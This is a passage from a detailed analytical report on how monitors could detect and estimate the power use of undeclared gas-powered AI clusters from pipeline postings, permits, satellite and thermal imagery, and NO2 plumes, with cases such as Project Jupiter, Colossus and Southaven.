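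That price wouldn't stop an AI developer. If gas at the hub cost $4 per million Btu, the reference cluster would spend about $560,000 a day on trucked gas, or roughly an eighth of its estimated revenue. The bigger problems are traffic and reliability. A trailer would have to arrive every 27 minutes, day and night, or every four minutes at 1 GW. A closed road could shut the cluster down within hours unless the site stored a lot of fuel.

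Trucks are therefore practical for starting a large site or running a small one, but they would be a poor permanent supply for a giant cluster. They are also easy to count. An observer at the gate who counted 54 large trailers of compressed gas arriving each day could work out, without seeing any documents, that the site was using about 150 MW.

### What a pipeline leaves behind

The pipeline planned for Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how much a monitor could see. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*, the company would bury a 24-inch pipe in a permanent right-of-way 50 feet wide. During construction it could use another 30 feet of width, plus 12 work areas. Over the pipeline's 17 miles, an 80-foot strip would cover about 165 acres. The company must restore the disturbed ground as far as practicable, so the strip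 should be easiest to see during construction. Structures at the surface stay visible for longer. These include the valves and meters, usually in a fenced yard, that gas passes through before it reaches a customer.

A 150 MW cluster needs a much smaller pipe. A pipe's capacity rises roughly with its diameter to the power of 2.5 at a given length and pressure. Project Jupiter's pipe would carry about 400 million cubic feet a day, so one about nine inches wide could supply the reference cluster. A crew could lay it along an existing road or pipeline corridor, where it would be much less noticeable than a new line across the desert.

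Most interstate pipelines need approval from FERC, which publishes the applications. This can give a monitor well over a year's notice. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana that is planned to start in February 2028, 19 months after its federal filing. The pipeline will supply new power plants owned by the utility Entergy, which will power Meta's Hyperion data center over the grid. Entergy is the pipeline's customer, so someone searching the gas contracts for Meta's name would find nothing.

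Apart from federal permits for water crossings, a developer building a pipeline within Texas needs approval only from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. Many developers now build their own pipelines. Crusoe filed for a 16-inch line to the power plant at Stargate Abilene, and a developer in Sweetwater included $120 million for a 31-mile extension in its plan for local tax financing. Developers also need agreements with landowners. The developer of a private line cannot force a sale, so a single landowner who refuses can make it change the route.

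Operators of islanded sites have a strong reason to sign a firm gas contract, because a supplier can cut off cheaper, interruptible service when the pipeline is full. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a firm contract sets a maximum daily quantity and names the points where gas enters and leaves the pipeline. One pipeline usually isn't enough for a site that must keep running, so developers may add backups that a monitor could also find, such as a second supply line, stored liquefied gas or generators that can also burn diesel.

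### Flows that anyone can look up

FERC requires interstate pipeline operators to post on public websites the capacity of each point where gas enters or leaves the system and the amount of gas scheduled there. They must update these figures whenever they schedule gas, which happens several times a day. Each quarter, they also publish a list of customers with firm contracts, including their maximum quantities and delivery points.

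These postings could partly replace the meter readings that an off-grid cluster avoids. If an interstate pipeline supplied the reference cluster directly, the pipeline operator's website would show a new delivery point taking about 35,000 million Btu a day, with almost no difference between weekdays and weekends. A monitor could download the figures from every interstate pipeline and search for that pattern.

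The posted quantities are orders rather than meter readings, though, and a customer may burn somewhat more or less than it scheduled and settle the difference later. An outsider may not recognize the name of the delivery point, and the customer may be a gas trader or a power company that serves the cluster. A daily total can't show the power swings of a training run.

These rules don't cover pipelines that operate within one state. In 2008 FERC ordered the larger ones to post daily flows at points that could handle at least 15,000 million Btu a day, less than half of what the reference cluster would use. Texas pipeline companies challenged the order, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2011 because FERC has no authority over intrastate pipelines. A monitor can often learn from the Railroad Commission's permits and maps that a Texas pipeline exists, but not how much gas it carries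 each day.

A cluster's gas use is also hard to isolate when it buys from a local utility. An interstate pipeline may post the total it delivers to a city's gas system, but that total combines the cluster with homes, offices and factories. Colossus 1 probably got its gas this way. An extra 34 million cubic feet a day would be obvious in a small town, especially in summer when nobody needs heating, but in a large city in January it could be mistaken for extra heating demand. The utility would know exactly how much gas the cluster bought, so a domestic regulator with the power to demand its records could get a better figure than the public.

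### From gas to megawatts

Commercial data firms already collect the pipeline postings every day to estimate how much gas the country's power plants burn, and the EIA has long relied on such estimates in its weekly gas report. The method works best for a plant with its own delivery point. Analysts can check the estimates against the fuel and output reports that grid-connected plants file with the EIA.

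Gas contracts allow a similar estimate before a plant starts running. At the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, Energy Transfer, one of the largest US pipeline companies, has contracted to supply 150 million cubic feet a day. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this much gas would run about 750 MW of the engines the developer has ordered, which implies an efficiency of about 39%. The pending air permit covers 5,230 MW, seven times as much. Either more gas contracts are coming, or the developer asked for a large permit before it knew how much gas it could get. A monitor who had only the permit could greatly overestimate the size of the project's first stage.

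Oracle's gas deal allows a rough check of the method. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reported an agreement for about 900 million cubic feet a day for three data centers, two of them in Texas. The third is probably Project Jupiter, whose pipeline belongs to an Energy Transfer subsidiary and would carry 400 million cubic feet a day. That leaves 500 million for the Texas sites, enough for 2.5 GW at the Hubbard engines' efficiency. Oracle's deal with the power company VoltaGrid for its Texas data centers was for 2.3 GW. The estimate is within 10% of that figure, but both numbers come from plans, and the estimate depends on the guess about the third site.

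The main uncertainty is the type of generator. The reference cluster's turbines produce 150 MW from 34 million cubic feet of gas a day. The same gas would produce about 170 MW in engines like Hubbard's and about 215 MW in fuel cells that are 50% efficient. A monitor who identifies the equipment from a permit or photograph can remove most of this uncertainty.

Spare generators matter much less when a monitor estimates a site's load from its fuel use. At Goodnight, different assumptions about spares put the load anywhere from 542 to 886 MW. With a measured gas flow and a known type of turbine, a monitor wouldn't need to guess how many generators were spares. The monitor does need the actual flow, because a pipeline's capacity or a contract's maximum may include room for growth.

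Project Jupiter shows how large that difference can be. KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) reports that the pipeline is planned to deliver 400,000 dekatherms (1 million Btu each) a day. The developers still planned to use turbines when the pipeline company applied to build it. At 35% efficiency, turbines would produce 1.7 GW around the clock from that much gas, about a fifth more than the roughly 1.4 GW the campus needs for computing and cooling. The developers now plan to use fuel cells instead. If those are 50% efficient, the same pipeline could run all 2.45 GW of them, far more than the campus's load.

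### The fight over Project Jupiter's pipeline

The pipeline also shows how easily opponents can find and contest a cluster's fuel supply. The $60 million line would bring gas to the campus from an existing El Paso Natural Gas pipeline. Transwestern, the Energy Transfer subsidiary, needed approval from FERC, the Bureau of Land Management and the New Mexico State Land Office, and agreements with private landowners.

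The federal land agency took only 14 days to complete an environmental review under emergency procedures, then authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of public land. The state controlled only about 0.6 miles of the route, but it refused to let the company build there. Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard rejected the application on March 20, 2026, five weeks after the company filed it, and rejected an appeal in July. The New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026) lists her reasons, including the data center's greenhouse gas emissions and its expected strain on the state's water.

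The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, raised another objection in October, telling FERC that its environmental review of the pipeline was inadequate because it left out the data center. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*, quotes him as arguing that the pipeline "has no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter". Such a pipeline is useful to a monitor because all the gas in it goes to one customer.

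Transwestern's contract required it to start deliveries on August 15, 2026. The day before the deadline, it told FERC that it now expected to start on February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues thought even that date was optimistic, because FERC would have to approve the project faster than any comparable one on record. They expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full plant in mid-2028. A monitor following the filings could have learned of the delay in August 2026.

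The delay may not stop the first chips from running, because Oracle is considering trucking in gas for Project Jupiter too. At SemiAnalysis's rate, the full campus would need about 500 trailers of compressed gas a day, or one every three minutes, so trucks could supply only a small part of the campus.

As with xAI's sites, nobody needed these documents to find Project Jupiter, because its developers had announced it. A pipeline in Texas that crossed only private land whose owners supported it would have produced fewer documents and given opponents fewer chances to object.

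### Computing in the oilfield

Cryptocurrency miners have run computers for years without ordinary fuel deliveries. Oil wells often produce gas as a by-product, and where there is no pipeline, the operator may burn it in a flare. Crusoe, now the developer of Stargate Abilene, started out by putting generators and shipping containers full of mining computers beside such wells. The gas goes a short distance from well to generator, so it needs no tanker trucks and doesn't appear in pipeline postings.

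The bitcoin mines use far less power than an AI cluster. When Crusoe sold its mining business in 2025, it had more than 400 containers, which used well under 1 MW each on average. In an earlier trial in North Dakota, Crusoe and ExxonMobil used up to 18 million cubic feet of gas a month. The reference cluster would burn almost twice that amount in a day.

To supply a large cluster from wells like these, an operator would have to build a network of small pipelines to collect gas from dozens of them. The operator could instead spread the computers among the wells, as the miners do. That works for mining because the machines hardly need to communicate, but chips training an AI model together would need a fast connection, which is hard to get at a remote well.

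Wells drilled for gas are a more realistic source. A new shale well in Pennsylvania can produce more than 10 million cubic feet a day at first, so a few could supply the reference cluster. Their output falls quickly, however, so the operator would have to keep drilling. A cluster could also take gas from a nearby processing plant, which already collects and cleans the output of many wells.

Thomas found that on-site power projects are concentrated near gas fields, and that five states account for 83% of the planned capacity. Pennsylvania's two projects sit above the Marcellus Shale, which produces 31% of the country's gas, and producers there increasingly want to sell directly to data centers. A private gas line from a producer to a neighboring cluster could avoid both the interstate postings and the local utility.

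Some records would remain, because producing states generally require well operators to report their monthly gas production, and many also ask where the gas goes. A monitor could look for gas that a producer sells or uses near the well rather than sending to a known pipeline. In a region with thousands of wells, 34 million cubic feet a day would be hard to pick out unless the monitor already had reason to suspect a particular producer.

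### Telling a cluster from a factory

Like a steady electricity load, a steady flow of gas doesn't identify an AI cluster. A plant that makes 1,000 tons of ammonia a day, for example, uses roughly as much gas as the reference cluster.

Ordinary power plants are easier to rule out. Most simple-cycle plants on the grid run mainly when demand is high, so their gas use rises in heat waves and falls overnight. A highly efficient plant may run almost constantly, but it sends its electricity to the grid and reports its output to the EIA. If a site burned enough gas to generate 150 MW but had no grid connection, a monitor would have good reason to ask what was using the power.

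Freight other than fuel is a further clue. An ammonia plant ships its product by rail, barge or pipeline, and a paper mill needs a constant supply of wood or pulp. A data center's product is data, so after construction it has little freight apart from equipment and any fuel trucks. Growth in gas use may also help distinguish a cluster from a factory. A new factory's consumption typically rises over weeks or months and then levels off, while a cluster's can rise in steps for a year or more as the operator installs more chips.

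A cryptocurrency mine would pass all these tests, so a monitor would still need evidence about the equipment or the customer. Even for a confirmed AI cluster, a steady flow of gas wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' requests.

A fuel flow that looks ordinary doesn't rule out a cluster either. An operator could build one inside a refinery or chemical complex that already has its own power plant. If the complex used ten times as much gas as the reference cluster, adding the cluster would increase the site's gas use by 10%, which the owner could explain as higher production. A monitor would then have to compare the site's gas use with its output, which would probably require the owner's records.

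## What can images and heat sensors show of an on-site power plant?

A cluster releases much more heat on site when it generates its own power. On grid power, the reference cluster releases about 150 MW of heat, and the waste heat from generating its electricity is released at power plants elsewhere. If it runs on its own turbines, all 430 MW of energy in the fuel they burn becomes heat on site, nearly three times as much. About 280 MW of that comes from the turbines, almost all of it in their exhaust.

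An operator who goes off-grid therefore avoids utility records but adds a large, hot power plant that satellites can photograph. But the plant isn't always next to the chips. Colossus 2's turbines are a mile from the data center, so someone who found them might not connect the two.

### What ordinary satellite images show

Most satellite images record reflected sunlight, as a normal camera does. The Federation of American Scientists study that used Colossus as a test case explains how to recognize each kind of equipment in them. Analysts need images in which each pixel covers no more than 50 cm of ground. Gas turbines have cylindrical exhaust stacks, which look like circles from above, and square gray air filters beside them. They usually stand in neat rows facing the same way. Backup diesel generators are smaller, pale boxes lined up along the walls of the data hall. Batteries also come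 in rows of container-sized boxes, so an analyst could confuse them with the generators.

A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the study. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings but not to count turbines.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI expects to find a substation even at sites that generate their own power, because nearly all of them will eventually connect to the grid. A site that never connects, such as Joule's planned campus in Utah, wouldn't need a substation for grid power and might use spare gas generators instead of diesel backups. A monitor who required all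 three features could miss such a site.

Analysts also lose one way to estimate a site's size when it is islanded. At Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists study compared a new substation with one of roughly the same size whose capacity the utility had published, and estimated that the new one could supply about 150 MW. The utility's plans confirmed the estimate. An off-grid site has transformers and switches too, but no utility publishes their capacity.

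The missing power lines can also be a clue, since a large plant without them must be supplying something nearby.

Repeated images show when a site is nearly ready. At Colossus 2, the battery facility looked complete to Epoch AI, and the turbines looked connected, with little construction left around them. Epoch AI concluded from this and Elon Musk's posts that 110,000 GB200 chips were operational, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The images couldn't show whether the turbines were running, so the conclusion depended partly on Musk's posts.

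Satellite images are just as useful in countries that publish little. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier, included in the Federation of American Scientists study, shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

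A cluster needs the same amount of cooling whether its electricity comes from the grid or from turbines next door. Epoch AI uses this to estimate power, starting with the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image. Its analysts count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the floor space of each unit. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas convert the result into electricity:

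IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

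At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model put their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. At about 15 MW per fan, the reference cluster would need about ten fans, or five such towers.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power of each chip, including its share of the server, and by a further 1.14 for other computing equipment. With 140 MW of IT power and 1,275 watts per H100, the estimate for the reference cluster is about 96,000 chips, close to the true 100,000. The monitor would have to know that the chips were H100s. Epoch AI usually infers the type from who owns the site, when it opened and which chips the owner was buying, which wouldn't work for an undeclared cluster with an unknown owner.

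Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the reference cluster, that means a range of 100 to 196 MW. In the two cases where Epoch AI could find the actual cooling capacity, the model's estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of a figure from another source. These comparisons probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it partly to fit the same data. The product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

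Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model produced an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW for a single building. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

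Piston engines at off-grid sites release part of their waste heat through radiators, which have rows of fans like the data center's cooling equipment. An analyst who mistook the radiators for that equipment would overestimate the data center's computing power.

The method also measures only how much power a site could use, and Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

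Even so, a cooling estimate is a valuable check on a permit. Goodnight's permit, for example, is consistent with a load from 542 to 886 MW. If the cooling equipment pointed to 542 MW, an error of a factor of 1.4 would give a range of about 390 to 760 MW, making loads above 760 MW unlikely.

### Finding a site that nobody has announced

The monitor can use these methods only after finding the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 US data centers that together had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The hub's database has since grown to 96 sites with a total power capacity of 19.6 GW. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

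Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It also concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so much of the remaining 54% is probably in data centers it hasn't studied rather than ones that nobody could find.

Some of Epoch AI's discoveries relied on images, but only after it had learned roughly where to look. For example, it read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for cleared land. It recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The search would have been much harder without the name of the county.

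The best evidence that images alone could be enough comes from a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample from satellite images. It missed the only four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were ten, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the classifier misses no more than about a quarter of such sites. With 100, that limit would fall to 3%. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a country with a million large buildings, mistaking one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads.

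The 10 MW cutoff has a physical explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small is unusual. A 1 MW cluster can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW cluster fits in a shipping container.

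The reference cluster is 15 times larger than the cutoff, so a careful search should find it if nobody has tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their number rests on a single analysis and that concealment could invalidate it. The Federation of American Scientists study is more pessimistic and warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without prior leads. Scher and Thiergart also expect that satellite images won't distinguish AI sites from other data centers. A row of gas turbines beside the building would make a data center easier to find but wouldn't show that it is used for AI, because other data centers also generate their own power.

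### Seeing which turbines are running

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, which is only part of the heat leaving a site. Most of a turbine's waste heat rises in the exhaust gas and mixes with the air, while the camera mainly records hot surfaces such as the inside of the stack.

How well this works depends on pixel size. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of city temperatures, uses images from the US Landsat program, which cover each place every 16 days with pixels 100 meters across. A stack 3 meters wide fills only 0.07% of such a pixel. Even at a surface temperature of 430°C, it would raise the pixel's apparent temperature by less than 1°C, which is often much less than the difference between a sunlit roof and the grass beside it.

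Coarse images probably can't distinguish a data center from a warehouse by the warming around it, although some reports suggest that they can detect data centers by their heat. Fortune (2026) describes a study of more than 6,000 data centers that found average warming of about 2°C, with effects up to 6.2 miles away. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, points out that the study only implicitly attributes this to waste heat. Waste heat is an unlikely cause, because the reference cluster's 150 MW, spread over a circle with a radius of 6.2 miles, comes to about half a watt per square meter, a tiny fraction of what the sun supplies. The warming more likely comes from replacing vegetation with roofs and pavement, and a warehouse would have the same effect.

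Much sharper thermal images are now available commercially. The HotSat-2 satellite, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, takes images with pixels 3.5 meters across. One stack can fill more than half of a pixel. Teague and colleagues give the satellite's wavelength range as about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. This range, known as mid-wave infrared, is well suited to detecting hot machinery. At 4 micrometers, a surface at 430°C gives off almost 1,000 times as much radiation as one at 27°C. At 11 micrometers, in the range that Landsat uses, the ratio is only about 14.

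HotSat-2 is less suited to measuring exact temperatures. Teague and colleagues explain that measuring sea surface temperature precisely requires two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air. This hardly matters for a power plant, since a monitor only needs to know which stacks are much hotter than their surroundings.

The clearest published example comes from Golden Pass, a gas export terminal in Texas. SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) describes how the firm AllSource Analysis compared thermal satellite images from May 3 and July 9. The analysts found heat at the exhaust stacks of the turbines that drive the terminal's compressors in July but not in May. They could also tell that different turbines in the terminal's own power plant were running on the two dates. Thermal cameras on planes and drones had already shown xAI's turbines running, but satellites don't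 need permission to fly over a site.

The result comes from a company that sells the images, and the analysts knew the terminal's layout in advance. An export terminal's turbines are typically larger than the trailer-mounted ones at AI sites. Still, the task was very close to what a monitor would need to do.

SatVu has also published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts the mine's consumption at 700 MW. According to SatVu (2025), the image has 3.5-meter resolution, and the heat from chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site were active. An AI cluster of the same size would look much the same. SatVu called this near-real-time activity, but the image must be from its first satellite, HotSat-1, and was probably taken well before SatVu released it in December 2025.

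Thermal images can reveal activity that a government hasn't disclosed. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 detected activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. But the company already knew where the refinery was, and for now thermal satellites are much better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering Texas once would take more than 43,000 images.

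Clouds are another problem because they block mid-wave infrared, although SatVu advertises a service that works "regardless of weather". The satellite can work at night, when no reflected sunlight confuses the reading, so a monitor has more chances to get a clear view than with an ordinary camera. More satellites would also add chances. HotSat-2 was the first of two launches SatVu planned for 2026, and the company wants eight satellites in all.

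More frequent images would also show how a site's temperature changes over a day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run constantly. A single image can't show this. It also can't prove that a turbine is running, because the metal stays warm for a while after the turbine stops.

Counting hot stacks is a better guide to a site's load than counting turbines, but it can still mislead. The reference cluster could run all its turbines, including spares, at 58% of capacity so that the others could take over immediately if one failed. Every stack would then be hot, and counting them would be no better a guide to load than counting turbines in an ordinary photograph.

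Drones and aircraft provide much finer detail. Epoch AI uses thermal drone images to determine when a data center starts operating, and the data firm SynMax used them at Stargate Abilene.

An operator that hid its data halls could still have trouble hiding the power plant. Teague and colleagues calculate that a 150 to 200 MW cluster on the seabed, 35 meters down, would probably warm the surface too little for satellites to detect in most open coastal waters. But gas turbines need air and somewhere to release their exhaust, so if the cluster had its own gas plant, the plant would have to be on shore or on a platform. A gas plant for underground halls would also need air and an outlet for its exhaust.

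### Turbines, engines and fuel cells compared

More efficient generators waste less heat. The table uses the efficiencies assumed earlier for each type and the 260 MW of generators that the reference cluster would probably install. The number of units depends on which generator models the operator buys.

| Power source | Efficiency | Heat from the generators | Total heat at the site | Units for 260 MW |
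|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Not applicable | None on site | 150 MW | None |
| Simple-cycle turbines | 35% | 280 MW | 430 MW | 8 to 16 |
| Piston engines | 39% | 235 MW | 385 MW | 13 to 520 |
| Fuel cells | 50% | 150 MW | 300 MW | Hundreds |

Turbines are the easiest to identify because each is large and has a wide, very hot stack. The Federation of American Scientists study doesn't describe engines or fuel cells, but their size and design suggest how they would look.

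Engines can stand in containers or inside a long building. In containers, they look like the diesel backups at any data center, but several hundred of them would be far more than a site needed for emergencies. If the engines are indoors, an analyst would look for rows of narrow exhaust pipes and radiators. The exhaust is hot, but each pipe is much narrower than a turbine's stack and fills only a small part of a 3.5-meter pixel. Several pipes close together would be easier to detect.

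Fuel cells would probably be the hardest to recognize. They come in cabinets of roughly 0.3 MW each and have no tall stacks, so from above they could pass for batteries or electrical equipment. The cells are very hot, but the cabinets are insulated and use much of the heat to warm the incoming air and fuel. The exhaust is therefore much cooler than a turbine's and spread over hundreds of outlets. A sharp thermal image might still show that the cabinets are warmer than batteries would be. A plant with 260 MW of fuel cells is also big enough that a monitor would easily see it, even if its purpose was unclear.

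### How much land would solar power need?

Solar panels and batteries would avoid the hot exhaust but need far more land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a design for a data center that draws 500 MW around the clock, with 90% of its power from the sun and 10% from gas. The solar panels cover 19.7 square miles, the batteries 0.12 and the gas plant 0.04.

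Scaled down to the reference cluster's 150 MW, the system would have about 1.5 million panels covering about 5.9 square miles (15 square kilometers), roughly a quarter of the area of Manhattan. The batteries would need about 23 acres and the gas plant about 8.

These figures apply to a sunny place such as the southwestern United States. A site farther north, or one without gas, would need more land. The gas plant supplies power during long stretches of bad weather, and replacing it would take many more panels and batteries than its 10% share suggests. Reinhardt works for a company that is developing software for such systems, so his estimates may be optimistic. As of August 2025, he knew of no data center running this way.

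The gas plant would produce hot exhaust only some of the time, so a thermal satellite that passed on a sunny day could miss it. The data center would still release 150 MW of heat, so its cooling equipment would be no smaller. The solar panels would be visible even in free satellite images. They would look like an ordinary solar farm, but a farm that size normally has a high-voltage line to carry power to customers. If the only cables led to a building in the middle with rows of cooling fans, a monitor would have good reason to look closer.

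## Can exhaust gases reveal a cluster from a distance?

Satellites can detect the exhaust of a large gas plant that has only basic pollution controls. In 2026 two research teams did so at xAI's plant in Southaven by measuring nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which forms from the NOx in turbine exhaust. The reference cluster's NOx emissions are near the limit of what the same instruments could confirm, and catalytic controls or fuel cells would reduce them to far below that limit. An operator can't easily remove the carbon dioxide, but it is much harder to detect because the air already contains so much.

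### How much does the reference cluster emit?

Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. The reference cluster burns about 35,000 million Btu a day, so it emits about 1,900 metric tons of carbon dioxide a day, or 680,000 a year. As a check, WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* reports an SELC estimate that 59 of xAI's turbines, with a capacity of 1.4 GW, would emit 7 to 8 million tons a year if they ran full time. Scaled to 150 MW, that is 2,050 to 2,350 tons a day. SELC's estimate is higher partly because it includes other greenhouse gases and because some of xAI's turbines are less efficient than the reference cluster's.

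A plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, while its NOx emissions also depend on its equipment. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives emission rates for each turbine model at Southaven. Turbines that only inject water to cool the flame emit 0.36 to 0.66 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. Those with a catalytic system, which uses ammonia to turn NOx into nitrogen and water, emit about 0.04 kg. Tests of seven such turbines at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, found about 0.02 kg.

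The table applies these rates to the reference cluster's 150 MW. Fuel cells are assumed to emit 92% less NOx than turbines with water injection. Annual NOx is in US short tons, as in air permits.

| Generator | Carbon dioxide, metric tons a day | NOx, kg an hour | NOx, tons a year | Unburned methane, kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines with water injection | 1,900 | 54–99 | 520–960 | Little |
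| Turbines with catalytic controls | 1,900 | 3–6 | 30–60 | Little |
| Piston engines | 1,700 | Depends on controls | Depends on controls | About 700 |
| Fuel cells | 1,300 | 4–8 | 40–80 | Little |

The earlier estimate of almost 900 tons of NOx was for permitting, so it assumed that all 260 MW of generators ran all year.

### How satellites measure a plume

The two most useful instruments are TROPOMI, on a European satellite, and NASA's TEMPO. Both measure sunlight reflected from the ground. NO2 absorbs particular wavelengths, so the amount of light missing at those wavelengths shows how much NO2 lies above each patch of ground. The method needs daylight and fairly clear skies.

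TROPOMI covers the world about once a day, in the early afternoon. Its pixels are 3.5 by 5.5 km at best, according to *Supervised segmentation of NO2 plumes from individual ships using TROPOMI satellite data* (2022). TEMPO stays above North America and measures every daylight hour, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. GEMS, a South Korean instrument, measures hourly over much of Asia. A whole power plant fits inside one pixel, so the images show only an area with more NO2 than its surroundings, not the plant's equipment.

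Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) turned such images into an emission rate in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They combined TEMPO images of Southaven over two weeks at a time, rotating each image around the plant so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Averaging the rotated images makes the plume stand out and blurs everything else. They then subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived, which removes most of Memphis's own pollution.

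The next step is to add up the NO2 along a line across the plume, which gives the mass in each meter of its length:

NOx emission rate = NO2 per meter of plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for the NOx that is still nitric oxide, which these instruments don't measure. If a plume held 5 grams of NO2 per meter and the wind blew at 3 meters per second, the plant would be emitting about 21 grams of NOx a second, or 75 kg an hour.

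The result depends on where the line crosses the plume. Close to the stacks, much of the nitric oxide hasn't yet turned into NO2, and far downwind the NO2 has begun to break down. Gauld and colleagues therefore kept only the highest fifth of their estimates, which come from the middle of the plume. They tested the method on seven US power plants with continuous monitors in their stacks. Its results were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they corrected their Southaven estimates by that factor.

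### Two very different answers for Southaven

Published figures for Southaven vary widely, partly because they cover different numbers of turbines and assume different running times.

| Source | What it covers | NOx, tons a year | NOx, kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | Annual limit for the 41 permanent turbines | 401 | 42 |
| NAACP | Potential emissions of 27 turbines | 1,700 | 176 |
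| Qiang and colleagues | Calculated emissions, April to July 2026 | 2,100 | 216 |
| WPLN | 59 turbines, from xAI's own emissions data | 4,400 | 456 |
| WPLN | 59 turbines, from an outside analyst | 5,300 | 549 |
| Gauld and colleagues | Satellite estimate, March to mid-August 2026 | 8,400 | 870 |

The plaintiffs' emissions figure has also risen with the number of turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* put the alleged total at more than 5,000 tons a year in November.

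The satellite estimate of 870 kg of NOx an hour is four times the figure from Qiang and colleagues, who used the turbines' operating hours and emission rates. They checked their figure against the gas deliveries that the pipeline company posts online. Using emission rates from stack tests, they calculated that the gas delivered from mid-July to September would produce 181 to 309 kg an hour. For the satellite estimate to be right, xAI's turbines would have to emit roughly three to five times as much NOx from the same gas as the stack tests indicate, or the plant would need another source of gas. The lower figure is therefore more likely. The correction factor that Gauld and colleagues applied to the satellite estimate comes from remote power plants and may not hold at the edge of a city, where other pollution is harder to subtract. But even without the correction, their estimate is 489 kg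 an hour, more than twice the figure from Qiang and colleagues.

This disagreement matters for estimating a cluster's electricity use from its exhaust. At 0.36 kg per megawatt-hour, emissions of 870 kg an hour would mean the plant was generating 2.4 GW, but its turbines had a total capacity of under 1.8 GW. The operating records used by Qiang and colleagues imply that it generated about 590 MW on average from April to July, or 40% of the capacity on site.

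The strength of the signal can also change for reasons that have little to do with the turbines. From spring to late summer, average capacity at Southaven rose by 17%, but the NO2 increase measured by TEMPO more than doubled. Weaker winds, which let the exhaust build up, explained about a third of the difference.

### How small a source can they detect?

Averaging satellite data over a longer period can reveal smaller sources. Using two-week averages, Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume at Southaven in December 2025, at about 530 kg an hour. The uncertainty was 220 kg an hour, so a source of 100 or 200 kg an hour would have been indistinguishable from noise.

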